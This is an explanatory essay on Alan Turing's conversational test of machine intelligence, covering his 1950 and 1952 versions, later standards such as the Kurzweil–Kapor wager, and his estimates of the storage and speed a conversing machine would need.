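# Turing's conversational test of intelligence and how much computation it requires

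## What did Turing propose in 1950, and what did he leave out?

The Turing test is a way of judging machine intelligence by conversation. A person exchanges typed messages with a machine and another human, sees neither, and has to say which is which. The English mathematician Alan Turing proposed the original version in October 1950, in the philosophy journal *Mind*. Only a few electronic computers existed then, and the one at his university, Manchester, could store about ten typed pages of text.

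Turing's test only requires a machine to hold a conversation, which might take much less computing power than doing everything a brain does. Turing expected this, and guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough, which is less than any estimate he cited for the brain. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, have since passed tests of this kind, so his guess can now be compared with real machines. But interpreting the guess requires knowing which abilities he expected of a machine and which he left out.

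### The game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a parlour game played by a man, a woman and an interrogator, with no machine involved. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and questions them before saying which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help, since the man can write the same.

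Turing wanted the answers typed so that voices would not reveal who was answering. His ideal arrangement was a teleprinter, a typewriter that prints in one room what someone types in another. Without one, a go-between could repeat the questions and answers.

Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as when a man and a woman played. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?" He called the hidden players "witnesses", whether human or machine.

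Some commentators have concluded from this set-up that the machine has to pass for a woman. In his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland argues that it does not. Later in the paper a man plays opposite the machine, and in a 1952 radio discussion Turing described a machine that tries to pass for a man. Copeland seems right about Turing's intention, but the 1950 wording is loose enough that the dispute continues. In the form that later became standard, the players' sex no longer matters and the interrogator has to tell the machine from the human. Here, "Turing test" means that later form, and "imitation game" means the 1950 game.

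### Why Turing changed the question

Turing distrusted the obvious way to settle whether machines can think, which is to define "machine" and "think" and see whether the definitions fit together. If the words mean what people commonly use them to mean, he wrote, then an opinion poll should settle the question, which is absurd. Common usage in 1950 also made the idea of a thinking machine harder to defend. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, found that the *Oxford English Dictionary* of the day contrasted a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will. By that definition, a thinking machine was close to a contradiction in terms, and one of the first critics of Turing's paper quoted the dictionary against him.

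Another of Turing's reasons was that the imitation game judges machines by the kind of evidence people already accept from one another. This comes out in his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in a June 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that nobody can check this from outside, in a machine or in a person. He said that we politely assume other people think, and that we use oral examinations to find out whether a student has understood something or merely learnt it by heart. He imagined examining the author of a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, then a winter's day, and keeps questioning the author until it is clear whether the author understands the comparison.

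Turing's proposal does not define thinking. In the 1952 broadcast, which Diane Proudfoot describes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he declined to give a definition and said he saw no need to agree on one. He also raised the objection that his game is unfair to machines. A man who tried to pass for a computer would fail at once, because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail because it thinks very differently from a man. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does turn out to play well. Copeland points out that success might therefore be enough to show that a machine thinks, but failure would not show that it doesn't.

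### What passes through the teleprinter

Turing thought his game had the advantage of drawing "a fairly sharp line" between people's physical and intellectual abilities. It does this by limiting communication to typed text, as he illustrated with a few sample questions.

The interrogator first asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge near Edinburgh. The witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. The interrogator then asks it to add 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds, the witness answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Finally, the interrogator describes a chess position in which the interrogator has only a king, the witness has a king and a rook, and it is the witness's move. After fifteen seconds, the witness names the rook move that gives checkmate.

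Turing's sample questions cover poetry, arithmetic and chess, and he thought that questions and answers could bring in almost any field of human endeavour. The chess problem can be posed and answered without a board. The sum is the most instructive of the three because it shows that written answers still reveal speed and accuracy, so a machine that gave the correct total at once would expose itself. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing wrote that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. A witness may also dodge a question, as the reply about the sonnet shows.

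Turing excluded physical appearance and abilities from the test. He said that no engineer or chemist claimed they could make a material indistinguishable from human skin, and that even with such a material, there would be little point in dressing up a thinking machine in it to make it more human. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to do well in beauty competitions, any more than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The witnesses may brag about their looks, strength or courage as much as they like, but the interrogator cannot ask for a demonstration.

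Turing held to this view in his radio talks. In 1951, in a passage that Gonçalves quotes, he said he hoped nobody would put great effort into giving machines a human shape, since the results would have "something like the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers". A year later he told listeners that the brain's consistency, which he compared to cold porridge, had no bearing on whether it thinks.

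The rules exclude the use of a body but allow talk about one. The first question in Turing's paper, from the game between the man and the woman, is about the length of the witness's hair, and the man has to invent a plausible answer. A machine without eyes or hair must be ready for the same question. Whether it can manage this without ever having seen anything is a separate problem.

### From chess to conversation

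Turing had been thinking about bodies for machines since at least 1948, when he wrote a report called "Intelligent Machinery" for the National Physical Laboratory, a British government institute. It was not published until the late 1960s, after his death in 1954. In it he considered the direct way to build a thinking machine, which is to replace every part of a man with machinery, including cameras for eyes and wheels for moving around. He dismissed this as "altogether too slow and impracticable". He preferred to see what could be done with a "brain" more or less without a body, with organs of sight, speech and hearing at most.

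Turing considered several activities for such a brain: games such as chess, learning languages, translating them, cryptography and mathematics. He favored those that require little contact with the outside world, which were games and cryptography and, to a lesser extent, translation and mathematics. He expected learning languages to impress people most, because it is "the most human of these activities". But it seemed to him to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible, so he settled for chess.

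The report ends with an early imitation game built on that choice. One man works a "paper machine", following written rules for playing chess and doing by hand what a computer would do. Another man, a rather poor player, sits in a second room and plays against either the paper machine or a third man, also a poor player, without knowing which. Turing said that he had tried something like this, and that the player may find it quite hard to tell which opponent he is facing. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) observe in *Turing's First Imitation Game* that chess suits the purpose because players can send their moves in standard notation and the physical traits of either opponent play no part.

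Temtsin and Bartneck also offer a less familiar reading, in which the game shows a man behaving like a machine as much as a machine behaving like a man. They base this on a remark in the report that a man comes near to being a machine only when he concentrates and shuts out the stimuli that otherwise keep reaching him. Playing chess makes him do this. They also suggest that Turing wanted poor players because they rely more on search and less on recognising familiar positions, but this draws on later psychological research and is less plausible as his own motive. The remark about concentration does fit the rest of the report, though. Turing assumed that the senses constantly interfere with a living brain, and he looked for a task in which that interference matters least.

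Two years later Turing had made language central, though he had earlier set it aside as infeasible. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, traces the change to the arguments of 1949. At a seminar in Manchester that October, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi disputed that a machine could represent the mind. He later dismissed chess as a proof of intelligence because anyone can write down its rules. Jefferson had argued that speech separates human beings from other animals, and in his copy of Jefferson's lecture Turing pencilled a mark beside a passage about Descartes and the parrot that repeats only what it has learnt. Gonçalves concludes that Turing's critics demanded mastery of language and that Turing conceded the point. Turing never gave this account, so it is an inference, but the dates and the pencil mark support it well. It would also explain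 why his first specimen question asks for a sonnet.

In 1950 Turing did not directly take up the difficulty he had seen in 1948, that language needs senses and movement. He came closest in his last section, where he proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. The machine would have no legs and perhaps no eyes, but he did not think this need cause much concern. He cited Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, as proof that education can take place provided that teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions "by some means or other".

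At the end of the paper, Turing asked which intellectual field machines should start with. He wrote that many people would choose something very abstract, like chess, but that one could also argue for giving the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and then teaching it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which approach was right and thought both should be tried. He therefore left open whether a machine needs a body to prepare for the game, even though the game does not test the body.

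### One computer for every machine

The rules so far don't define "machine". Turing at first wanted to allow any engineering technique but exclude "men born in the usual manner". But he noticed that a biologist might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, and nobody would call that building a thinking machine. So he allowed only digital computers. He argued that this is hardly a restriction, though it looks like a severe one.

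Turing's argument concerns what he called discrete-state machines, which can be treated as jumping from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel is in the third of its three positions. A small table can describe everything the wheel does by listing the next position for each position and lever setting, and whether the lamp is lit in each position. A digital computer can store the current position, read the lever, look up the next position in the table, and report whether the lamp is on. Nobody could tell the computer from the wheel by these reports alone.

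The same procedure works for a discrete-state machine of any size if the computer has enough storage and speed. The computer needs a new program for each machine it mimics, but no new hardware. Turing called this property universality. Since digital computers are themselves discrete-state machines, any one can mimic any other under the same condition. The question about all imaginable computers therefore reduces to whether a single computer could play the game well, given more storage, more speed and a suitable program.

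Turing granted that a brain is not a discrete-state machine, and that a small change in a nerve impulse can make a large difference to what follows. His reply again relied on the teleprinter, which limits the interrogator to typed answers. In his example, the interrogator asks a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuously varying quantities, for the value of π. Its answer will be slightly off in a way that no digital computer can predict exactly. But a digital computer can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable odds for each, and the interrogator will find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. The computer only has to give the right sort of answer, which is easier than giving the same answer. The example cannot prove that a computer could imitate a brain as easily.

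Universality does not determine how many resources an imitation requires. Turing discussed those requirements in a June 1951 letter to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves reproduces. He told her that any finite machine left to itself must eventually repeat itself, so it is easy in theory to make one machine imitate another. By that method, however, the imitating machine grows exponentially with the size of the original, meaning that each unit added to the original multiplies the size of the imitating machine by a constant factor. He thought Worsley's methods could probably reduce this to a fixed multiple of the original's size. In another letter to Worsley from about the same time, he called the difference between brain and machine "largely a quantitative matter".

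### The units

If the matter is quantitative, it needs units. Turing's own was the binary digit, now shortened to bit: the amount of information in a choice between two possibilities, such as a switch that is on or off. Two switches have four joint settings, three have eight, and *n* switches have 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Turing defined the storage capacity of a machine by running this backwards, as the logarithm to base two of the number of states the machine can be in:

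storage capacity in bits = log<sub>2</sub>(number of states)

The clicking wheel has three states, and log<sub>2</sub> 3 is about 1.6, so its capacity is about 1.6 bits. The Manchester computer had about 2<sup>165,000</sup> states, so its capacity was about 165,000 bits. The logarithm makes the numbers manageable and allows capacities to be added. Two wheels side by side have nine joint states, and log<sub>2</sub> 9 is about 3.2, twice the capacity of one. Turing applied the same measure to paper. A hundred sheets, each with fifty lines of thirty decimal digits, can hold any of 10<sup>150,000</sup> different texts, so their capacity is roughly 500,000 bits, about three times that of the Manchester computer.

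Universality requires both storage and speed. Computing work is now usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Multiplying 3.7 by 0.52 is one FLOP. FLOP is easy to confuse in print with FLOP/s, the number of such operations done per second. A machine that runs at a billion FLOP/s takes a thousand seconds, or about seventeen minutes, to finish a task of a trillion FLOP.

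The machines that now hold conversations are language models. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units, trained to predict the next piece of text. Its makers can then set it up to hold a conversation. The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they take up most of its storage space. At sixteen bits per parameter, a common choice, a billion parameters occupy sixteen billion bits, a size that can be compared with Turing's storage figure. The model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word, so a conversation of a thousand words is perhaps 1,300 tokens long.

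## What would count as meeting Turing's standard?

How much computation a machine needs to hold a conversation depends on how demanding the conversation is. A program may need far less to pass for human with a stranger for five minutes than to satisfy a suspicious expert for an afternoon. Turing described both stricter and looser standards, and later writers have often confused them.

### The criterion and the prediction

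A machine meets Turing's standard if the interrogator errs as often when it takes the man's place as when the game is between a man and a woman. Turing gave no error rate, and it would depend on how well men can pass for women in writing. If interrogators could never tell the man from the woman, they would be wrong half the time, and the machine would have to do equally well. If men usually gave themselves away and interrogators erred in one game out of ten, the machine would need to fool them only once in ten games. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges dismissed the game between the man and the woman as a red herring, but Copeland replies in his introduction to Turing's paper that it is part of how the test is scored.

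Later in the paper, Turing restated the question without the comparison. In this version, the computer has to play "satisfactorily" against a man, but Turing did not say how often a satisfactory player wins.

The well-known figures come from another passage, in which Turing said he believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers, with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> bits, to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a right identification after five minutes. This was a prediction about the state of the art around 2000, and he did not present it as a pass mark. The prediction is easier to compare with later results when expressed as a win rate, the share of three-party games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. Turing predicted a win rate of at least 30%, where guessing would give 50%.

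Copeland, introducing the 1952 discussion in Turing's collected writings, cites two books that reverse the figure, claiming Turing predicted that machines would fool the interrogator 70% of the time. Confusing the prediction with the criterion is common enough that Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) warn against it in *Who are you?*, a study of machines that imitate particular people.

The distinction matters for computation because Turing's guess of a billion bits was part of the prediction. The fair comparison is therefore a machine that wins about three games in ten after five minutes of questioning. Turing did not say that a billion bits would be enough to meet the criterion, or to keep up the pretence for an hour.

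### The jury of 1952

Turing described the test again in a radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), which the BBC broadcast on 14 and 23 January. The other speakers were Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite.

In this version, a jury replaces the single interrogator and questions one hidden witness at a time. The machine passes if a "considerable proportion" of the jury believe it is a man. Turing wanted each jury to judge many times, sometimes with a real man as the witness, to keep jurors from answering "machine" every time. Jurors should not be experts on machines, but they may ask or say anything, including accusing the witness of only pretending to be a man. The machine may use tricks such as waiting before it answers or making spelling mistakes. Turing did not say how long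 the questioning should last or what proportion is considerable.

Copeland considers the jury version a worse design than the three-party game. An interrogator who faces two witnesses knows that exactly one is a machine, but a juror determined not to be fooled can call every witness a machine. Something like this happened in January 2000 at the Loebner competition, an annual contest for conversational programs, where judges mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human. The same program could therefore score worse before a jury than in a three-party game.

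Newman said he would like to attend such a match and perhaps write some of the questions. He supposed it would be a long time before a machine could "stand any chance with no questions barred". Turing agreed: "at least 100 years, I should say." That means 2052 at the earliest, half a century after the date in his 1950 prediction.

Copeland reconciles the two dates by reading the later one as a prediction of more substantial success, in which jurors err as often as they do in the game between a man and a woman. On that reading, Turing expected a modest performance by 2000 and this fuller success no earlier than 2052. This is possible, but Newman's phrase was "any chance", which is a much lower bar than equality. Unrestricted questions are also unlikely to explain the later date, since the 1950 game already allowed almost any subject. Turing may have imagined tougher questioners, including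 Newman, or he may have become less hopeful. His answer was probably not careless, since according to IEEE Spectrum the speakers read from prepared scripts and Turing revised the draft more than anyone else.

### Two hours with each judge

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a bet that required them to specify what Turing had left open. Kapor predicted that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which go to a foundation of the winner's choice. According to Kapor's essay *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), the computer must communicate by text "at least as competently as a person".

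The rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), provide for three human judges, three human foils whom the judges do not know, and one computer. Each judge chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours. That makes eight hours per judge and twenty-four hours in all. The candidates may invent their life stories. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
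- When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three foils.

The ranking makes the test considerably harder, because the computer has to seem at least as human as most of the real people. A session includes at least three such trials, though the general rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third member settles the details. The rules do not bar the committee from choosing experts as judges, whereas Turing would have excluded them.

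A machine that does well for five minutes could still be far too unreliable for a two-hour test. Suppose it answers twice a minute, and each answer independently has a one-in-twenty chance of revealing that it is a machine. Its chance of lasting five minutes, or ten answers, without a slip is about 60% (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60). Over two hours it gives 240 answers, and that chance falls to about one in 220,000. To get back to 60%, it would have to slip only once in about 470 answers. Real slips are not independent, and a judge may forgive a few, so these numbers are only illustrative. Greater reliability may require more storage or more computation per reply.

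The bet still appears to be open. It runs to the end of 2029, and nobody seems to have announced a result under its rules. Kurzweil did not claim victory in 2014, when a chatbot named Eugene Goostman made headlines for supposedly passing a Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

### What would a pass show?

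If intelligence is nothing more than the ability to converse, the smallest machine that meets one of these standards shows how little computation intelligence needs. But if conversation is only evidence of intelligence, a machine might converse using little computation without being intelligent, and its size would show only how little computation conversation needs.

The philosopher Ned Block attributed the stronger view to the test in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He took the test to equate intelligence with a capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal stimuli, and argued against that idea by imagining a machine that looks up its replies. Hodges and others have likewise called the test an operational definition, which defines something by how it is measured. Turing gave this reading some support by calling the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve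 discussion". But he refused to define thinking, and such a definition would contradict his concession that a thinking machine might lose the game.

Shieber (2007) points out in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that a machine typing random characters has a tiny chance of producing a perfect conversation, so intelligence cannot consist in passing the test once. Turing avoided this problem by referring to chances and repeated judgements.

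A weaker claim is that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary. Copeland compares passing to breathing unaided, which shows that a person is alive, though a patient on a ventilator is alive too. Turing's concession fits the view that passing isn't necessary. He is less clear about whether it is sufficient, and Copeland calls it only "arguably" sufficient.

The philosopher James Moor made a more modest proposal in *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976). He argued that we believe other people think because this belief is part of a theory that explains what they do, and that we could learn in the same way whether a computer thinks. Passing the test would then be good inductive evidence of thinking, though further evidence could overturn that conclusion. This is close to Turing's comparison with oral examinations.

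Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, objects that Turing had no interest in using the game to discover inner processes. She cites Newman's remark in the broadcast that the jury may not "go behind the scenes and criticise the method". But that rule limits how the jury gathers evidence, and outward behaviour can still be evidence of inner processes.

Moor's argument depends on thinking being the best explanation of the machine's behaviour. Douglas Stalker disputed this in a 1978 reply, arguing that a computer's program and physical workings explain its behaviour better. Moor answered that a mechanical explanation need not rule out one in terms of thought. Turing had recognised the appeal of views like Stalker's in 1952. He said that once people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they regard the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work",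 though he did not say that they are right.

Copeland and Proudfoot both read Turing's claim as limited to the actual world, so an imaginary machine too large to build or too slow to answer is not a counterexample. The broadcast supports this reading. When Newman complained that a routine for analysing every possible game of chess would take thousands of millions of years to run, Turing replied that all the real technical difficulty lay in this "time factor". If Copeland and Proudfoot are right, the test is convincing partly because computation is limited.

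Proudfoot goes further and compares intelligence to colour. On her account, a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game, just as an object is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. Her best evidence is the 1948 report, in which Turing treats intelligence as an "emotional concept" that depends partly on the observer's state of mind. The evidence for using an average interrogator is weaker, because the phrase comes from Turing's prediction for 2000 and not from his criterion, though the non-expert jury in his 1952 version gives her some support.

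Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, concludes that Turing can only have meant the game as a thought experiment to criticise his opponents and guide research. This would explain why he left so many details open. It also fits his answer to why nobody tried the experiment at once, which was that he was asking about imaginable computers, not existing ones. Yet he said he had tried a version of the chess game, and he gave his prediction in minutes and percentages. He seems to have used the imitation game mainly as an argument while expecting that people could one day play it.

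### From five minutes to an expert's afternoon

Critics of the test have often imagined a much tougher interrogator than Turing did. The cognitive scientist Robert French proposed one who measures how quickly witnesses recognise words, since people recognise "butter" faster just after seeing "bread". He argued that a machine could match such timings only if it had experienced the world as people do. Copeland replies in his commentary on Turing's broadcast that the rules allow questions but no measuring equipment, and that Turing excluded experts on machines. An expert limited to typed questions is still a useful upper limit, even though Turing did not require a machine to face one.

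| Standard | Who asks | Time | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's prediction for about 2000 | An average interrogator | 5 minutes | Win rate of at least 30% |
| Turing's criterion, 1950 | An interrogator of unstated skill | Not stated | As many errors as in the man-and-woman game |
| Turing's jury, 1952 | People who are not experts on machines | Not stated | A "considerable proportion" believe the machine is a man |
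| Kurzweil–Kapor wager, 2002 | Three judges chosen by a committee | 2 hours per candidate | Two of three judges convinced, and a median rank at least equal to that of two of the three foils |
| Expert questioning (an upper limit, not Turing's) | An expert on machines | Several hours | Win rate of about 50% |

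## How much computing did Turing think a machine would need?

Turing's estimate takes up one paragraph near the end of his 1950 paper and is mostly about storage. He wrote that estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> bits. He favored the lower values and believed that the higher kinds of thinking use only a very small fraction of this capacity, most of which probably holds visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if playing the imitation game satisfactorily took more than 10<sup>9</sup> bits, "at any rate against a blind man".

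Turing's figure of a billion bits was a guess. He knew the computers of his day very well but knew much less about the brain. He began the same section of the paper by admitting that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and he said the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

### How big is a billion bits?

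A billion bits is 125 megabytes, about a thousandth of the storage on a 128-gigabyte phone. In 1950, a billion bits was about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer. It would fill about 200,000 of the sheets of digits that Turing used to illustrate storage.

Turing put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, so his machine could store only half of it word for word. He also called 10<sup>7</sup> bits "a very practicable possibility even by present techniques". The game would then need at most a hundred times the storage he thought engineers could already build. Reaching that in fifty years would require growth of less than 10% a year, and Turing thought it unlikely that engineering would fall short.

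In this passage a billion bits is an upper limit, since Turing would have been surprised if a machine needed more. If the brain holds 10<sup>10</sup> bits, as he was inclined to think, a billion is a tenth of that, which is more than the "very small fraction" he thought the higher kinds of thinking used. Either he was estimating generously, or he allowed for the many other things a witness has to remember.

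### Why a blind man?

The interrogator cannot see the witnesses but can ask them about things they have seen, such as which of two famous buildings has more windows or what a bicycle looks like from above. A sighted man can answer from visual memory, which Turing thought takes up most of the brain's storage. A machine playing against him would need some way to match those answers, and Turing was less willing to say that a billion bits would be enough for this. A man blind from birth has no visual memories, so asking about remembered sights would not help the interrogator tell him from the machine.

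Turing was fairly confident that a billion bits would be enough for a machine to play against a blind man, but he gave no figure for a sighted one. Specifying a blind opponent does not lower the standard of intelligence, because nobody doubts that blind people think. In his prediction for about 2000, Turing used the same 10<sup>9</sup> bits without mentioning blindness. He presumably thought that a machine without a large visual memory could still win three in ten five-minute games against ordinary opponents. Blind people also learn much about how things look from what others tell them, and a machine might do the same.

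### The figures of 1947 and 1951

Turing had been using 10<sup>10</sup> bits as his figure for human memory since at least February 1947, when he lectured to the London Mathematical Society (the text is in *The Essential Turing*, Copeland, 2004). He was describing the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE, a computer he had designed for the National Physical Laboratory. It was to store about 200,000 bits as pulses of sound in some 200 tubes of mercury, which he thought was probably comparable with the memory of a minnow. He said that most of human memory probably went on visual impressions and "other comparatively wasteful ways", and he hoped to make real progress with only a few million bits, especially in a limited field such as chess.

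Turing did not explain where the brain figure came from, but it is about one bit for each nerve cell by the counts of the time. In the radio discussion of January 1952, Jefferson said that estimates of the number of cells in the brain ran from ten to fifteen thousand million, and Turing was willing to treat half a million digits in a computer as equivalent to half a million nerve cells.

Turing's letters show a continuing interest in the question. In the summer of 1948 he discussed the number of neurons in the brain with I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with him on wartime codebreaking (Turing and Good, 1948). That September he was glad to find that his own estimate was not too far out (Turing, 1948). In February 1951 he also wrote to the anatomist J. Z. Young about the brain's storage capacity (Turing, 1951). One bit per cell is a crude rule, since much of what a brain remembers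 may lie in the far more numerous connections between cells. Later counts also put the number of cells nearer 10<sup>11</sup>. Turing did not name anyone who had arrived at the upper figure of 10<sup>15</sup>.

Turing's next public estimate was lower. In a BBC talk of 15 May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), he said that existing computers probably lacked the storage to imitate anything as complicated as the human brain, though they might well have the speed. He thought the task would probably need a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. Based on the 1950 capacity of 165,000 bits, that is about 16 million bits. But a new computer had replaced the old one at Manchester in February 1951, and in 1952 Turing gave the current machine's capacity as half a million digits. A hundred times that is 50 million, which is still only a twentieth of the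 billion he had mentioned for the game and a two-hundredth of his lower figure for the whole brain.

The words "at least" prevent an outright contradiction. Turing also said that a machine of the same size or smaller would do if people found better ways to store information, so he may have been thinking partly of physical bulk. The talk was for a general audience, and the figure looks like a rough minimum. The billion bits of 1950 is better evidence of what he thought the game required, because he was writing about the game and gave other figures in the same unit.

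| Turing's figure | Bits | In Manchester computers of 165,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Planned ACE, 1947 | 200,000 | About 1 |
| Enough for "real progress", 1947 | A few million | Roughly 20 |
| Practicable in 1950 | 10<sup>7</sup> | 60 |
| Minimum for imitating a brain, 1951 | 1.6 × 10<sup>7</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 100 to 300 |
| Ceiling for the imitation game, 1950 | 10<sup>9</sup> | 6,000 |
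| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 11th edition | 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 12,000 |
| Brain, 1947 figure and low end in 1950 | 10<sup>10</sup> | 60,000 |
| Brain, high end in 1950 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 6 billion |

Jefferson made a similar estimate in 1952. He thought matching the brain's cells would take 20,000 or more machines like the one at Manchester, but he doubted that size was the whole problem. He thought many of the parts would need to be redesigned to make them more flexible. Turing replied, "It really is the size that matters in this case." He said that if any machine could do the job, an existing computer could do it too, given more storage. This is his universality argument again, and it explains why he counted storage so carefully.

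### Sixty programmers for fifty years

Someone would still have to supply the program. In the 1951 talk, Turing compared the problem to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island. The writer doesn't have enough paper, and wouldn't know what to write on it anyway. The paper stands for storage, and Turing thought the shortage of it was only a technical or financial difficulty, while not knowing what to write was more fundamental.

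In 1950 he had estimated how long the writing would take. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years × 60 workers ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> digits

One person would need about 2,700 years to write the program. Turing's estimate of about sixty people working over fifty years is optimistic, because it assumes that nobody takes a day off and, as he noted, that no work is thrown away. At 250 working days a year, the job would take eighty people, before allowing any time to find mistakes or make the pieces fit together. The estimate also assumes that the programmers know what to write. Turing concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

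### A machine that goes to school

Turing proposed letting the machine learn most of what it needed. An adult mind, he wrote, results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. So programmers could write a program for a child's mind and then teach it, instead of writing one for an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, programmers would have to write only the mechanism. As a first approximation, he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child, which is far less than 3,000 working years. The machine might still need a billion bits of storage, but programmers would not have to fill it digit by digit.

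Turing had been moving towards this idea since at least his 1947 lecture, in which he imagined a computer that altered its own instructions beyond recognition yet still did useful work. He compared it to a pupil who learns much from his master and adds much more by his own efforts. In the 1948 report he described networks of simple units, rather like nerve cells, connected largely at random, and proposed that suitable training could organise them. He thought an infant's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, was such a network.

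By 1950 Turing had taught one child machine "a few things", but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. In his introduction to Turing's paper, Copeland says this probably refers to the 1948 work, in which Turing organised a network on paper.

Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learnt, then change the design and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

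Rewards and punishments would play a part in the teaching, but Turing saw that they carry very little information. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil cannot receive more information than the total number of rewards and punishments. Turing imagined a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by guessing at the text, with a blow for every wrong guess, and thought the child would end up very sore. A signal that is either a reward or a punishment conveys at most one bit, so a teacher who gave one every second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to convey the billion bits in Turing's storage figure.

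For this reason Turing wanted other channels, which he called "unemotional", so that the teacher could give the machine orders in some language. He also considered building in a complete system of logical inference. Most of the store would then hold definitions and propositions, including established facts, conjectures and statements given by an authority. Such a machine would use its billion bits mainly to store knowledge as sentences, which suits a game played by teleprinter.

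### Would the machines be fast enough?

Turing thought computers probably did not need to be any faster than they were in 1950. The parts comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He called this a "margin of safety" that could cover losses of speed from many causes.

The claim fits the priorities he had set out in 1947, when he told the mathematicians that a computer needs speed to be commercially valuable, but needs a large store to do anything more than "rather trivial operations". He used the ACE as an example. If instructions filled its entire store and it carried out each of them once, it would finish within sixteen seconds, even if they were all of the slowest kind. To run longer it would have to repeat instructions, and a faster machine with the same store would only finish sooner.

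But the thousandfold margin compares a single part of a computer with a single nerve cell. The brain has roughly 10<sup>11</sup> nerve cells, and they work at the same time, whereas the computers Turing had in mind carried out one instruction after another. If such a computer has to imitate every cell, it needs at least 10<sup>11</sup> operations for each step that the brain takes all at once. Suppose each operation takes a thousandth of the time a nerve cell needs. The computer is then slower than the brain by a factor of

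10<sup>11</sup> ÷ 10<sup>3</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>

At that rate, five minutes of conversation would take about 950 years. With 10<sup>10</sup> cells, the low end of the range Jefferson gave, it would still take 95 years.

This shortfall arises only if all the cells matter and the computer has to imitate them one at a time. Turing believed that most of the brain's storage was irrelevant to the higher kinds of thinking, and he may have believed the same of its activity. A program could also reach the same answers in fewer steps, as a calculator adds two numbers without imitating a clerk's brain. But the thousandfold speed margin covers the work of only about a thousand cells at once. Turing's conclusion about speed therefore depended on how much of the brain's simultaneous work a conversation requires, which he did not estimate.

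A large store also takes time to read. The ACE was to handle one bit per microsecond, and at that rate reading a billion bits once would take about seventeen minutes, more than three times as long as the test in Turing's prediction. Such a machine could consult only a small part of its memory for each reply, so it would need a way to find the relevant part without reading the rest.

Turing suggested how it might do so in "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", written in about 1951, which Copeland also reprints. The machine would keep a chronological list of every statement made to it or by it, along with indexes to the list, such as an alphabetical index of words and when they occurred. When it had to decide what to do, it would look up similar situations, check what it had chosen and how well that had turned out, and choose accordingly.

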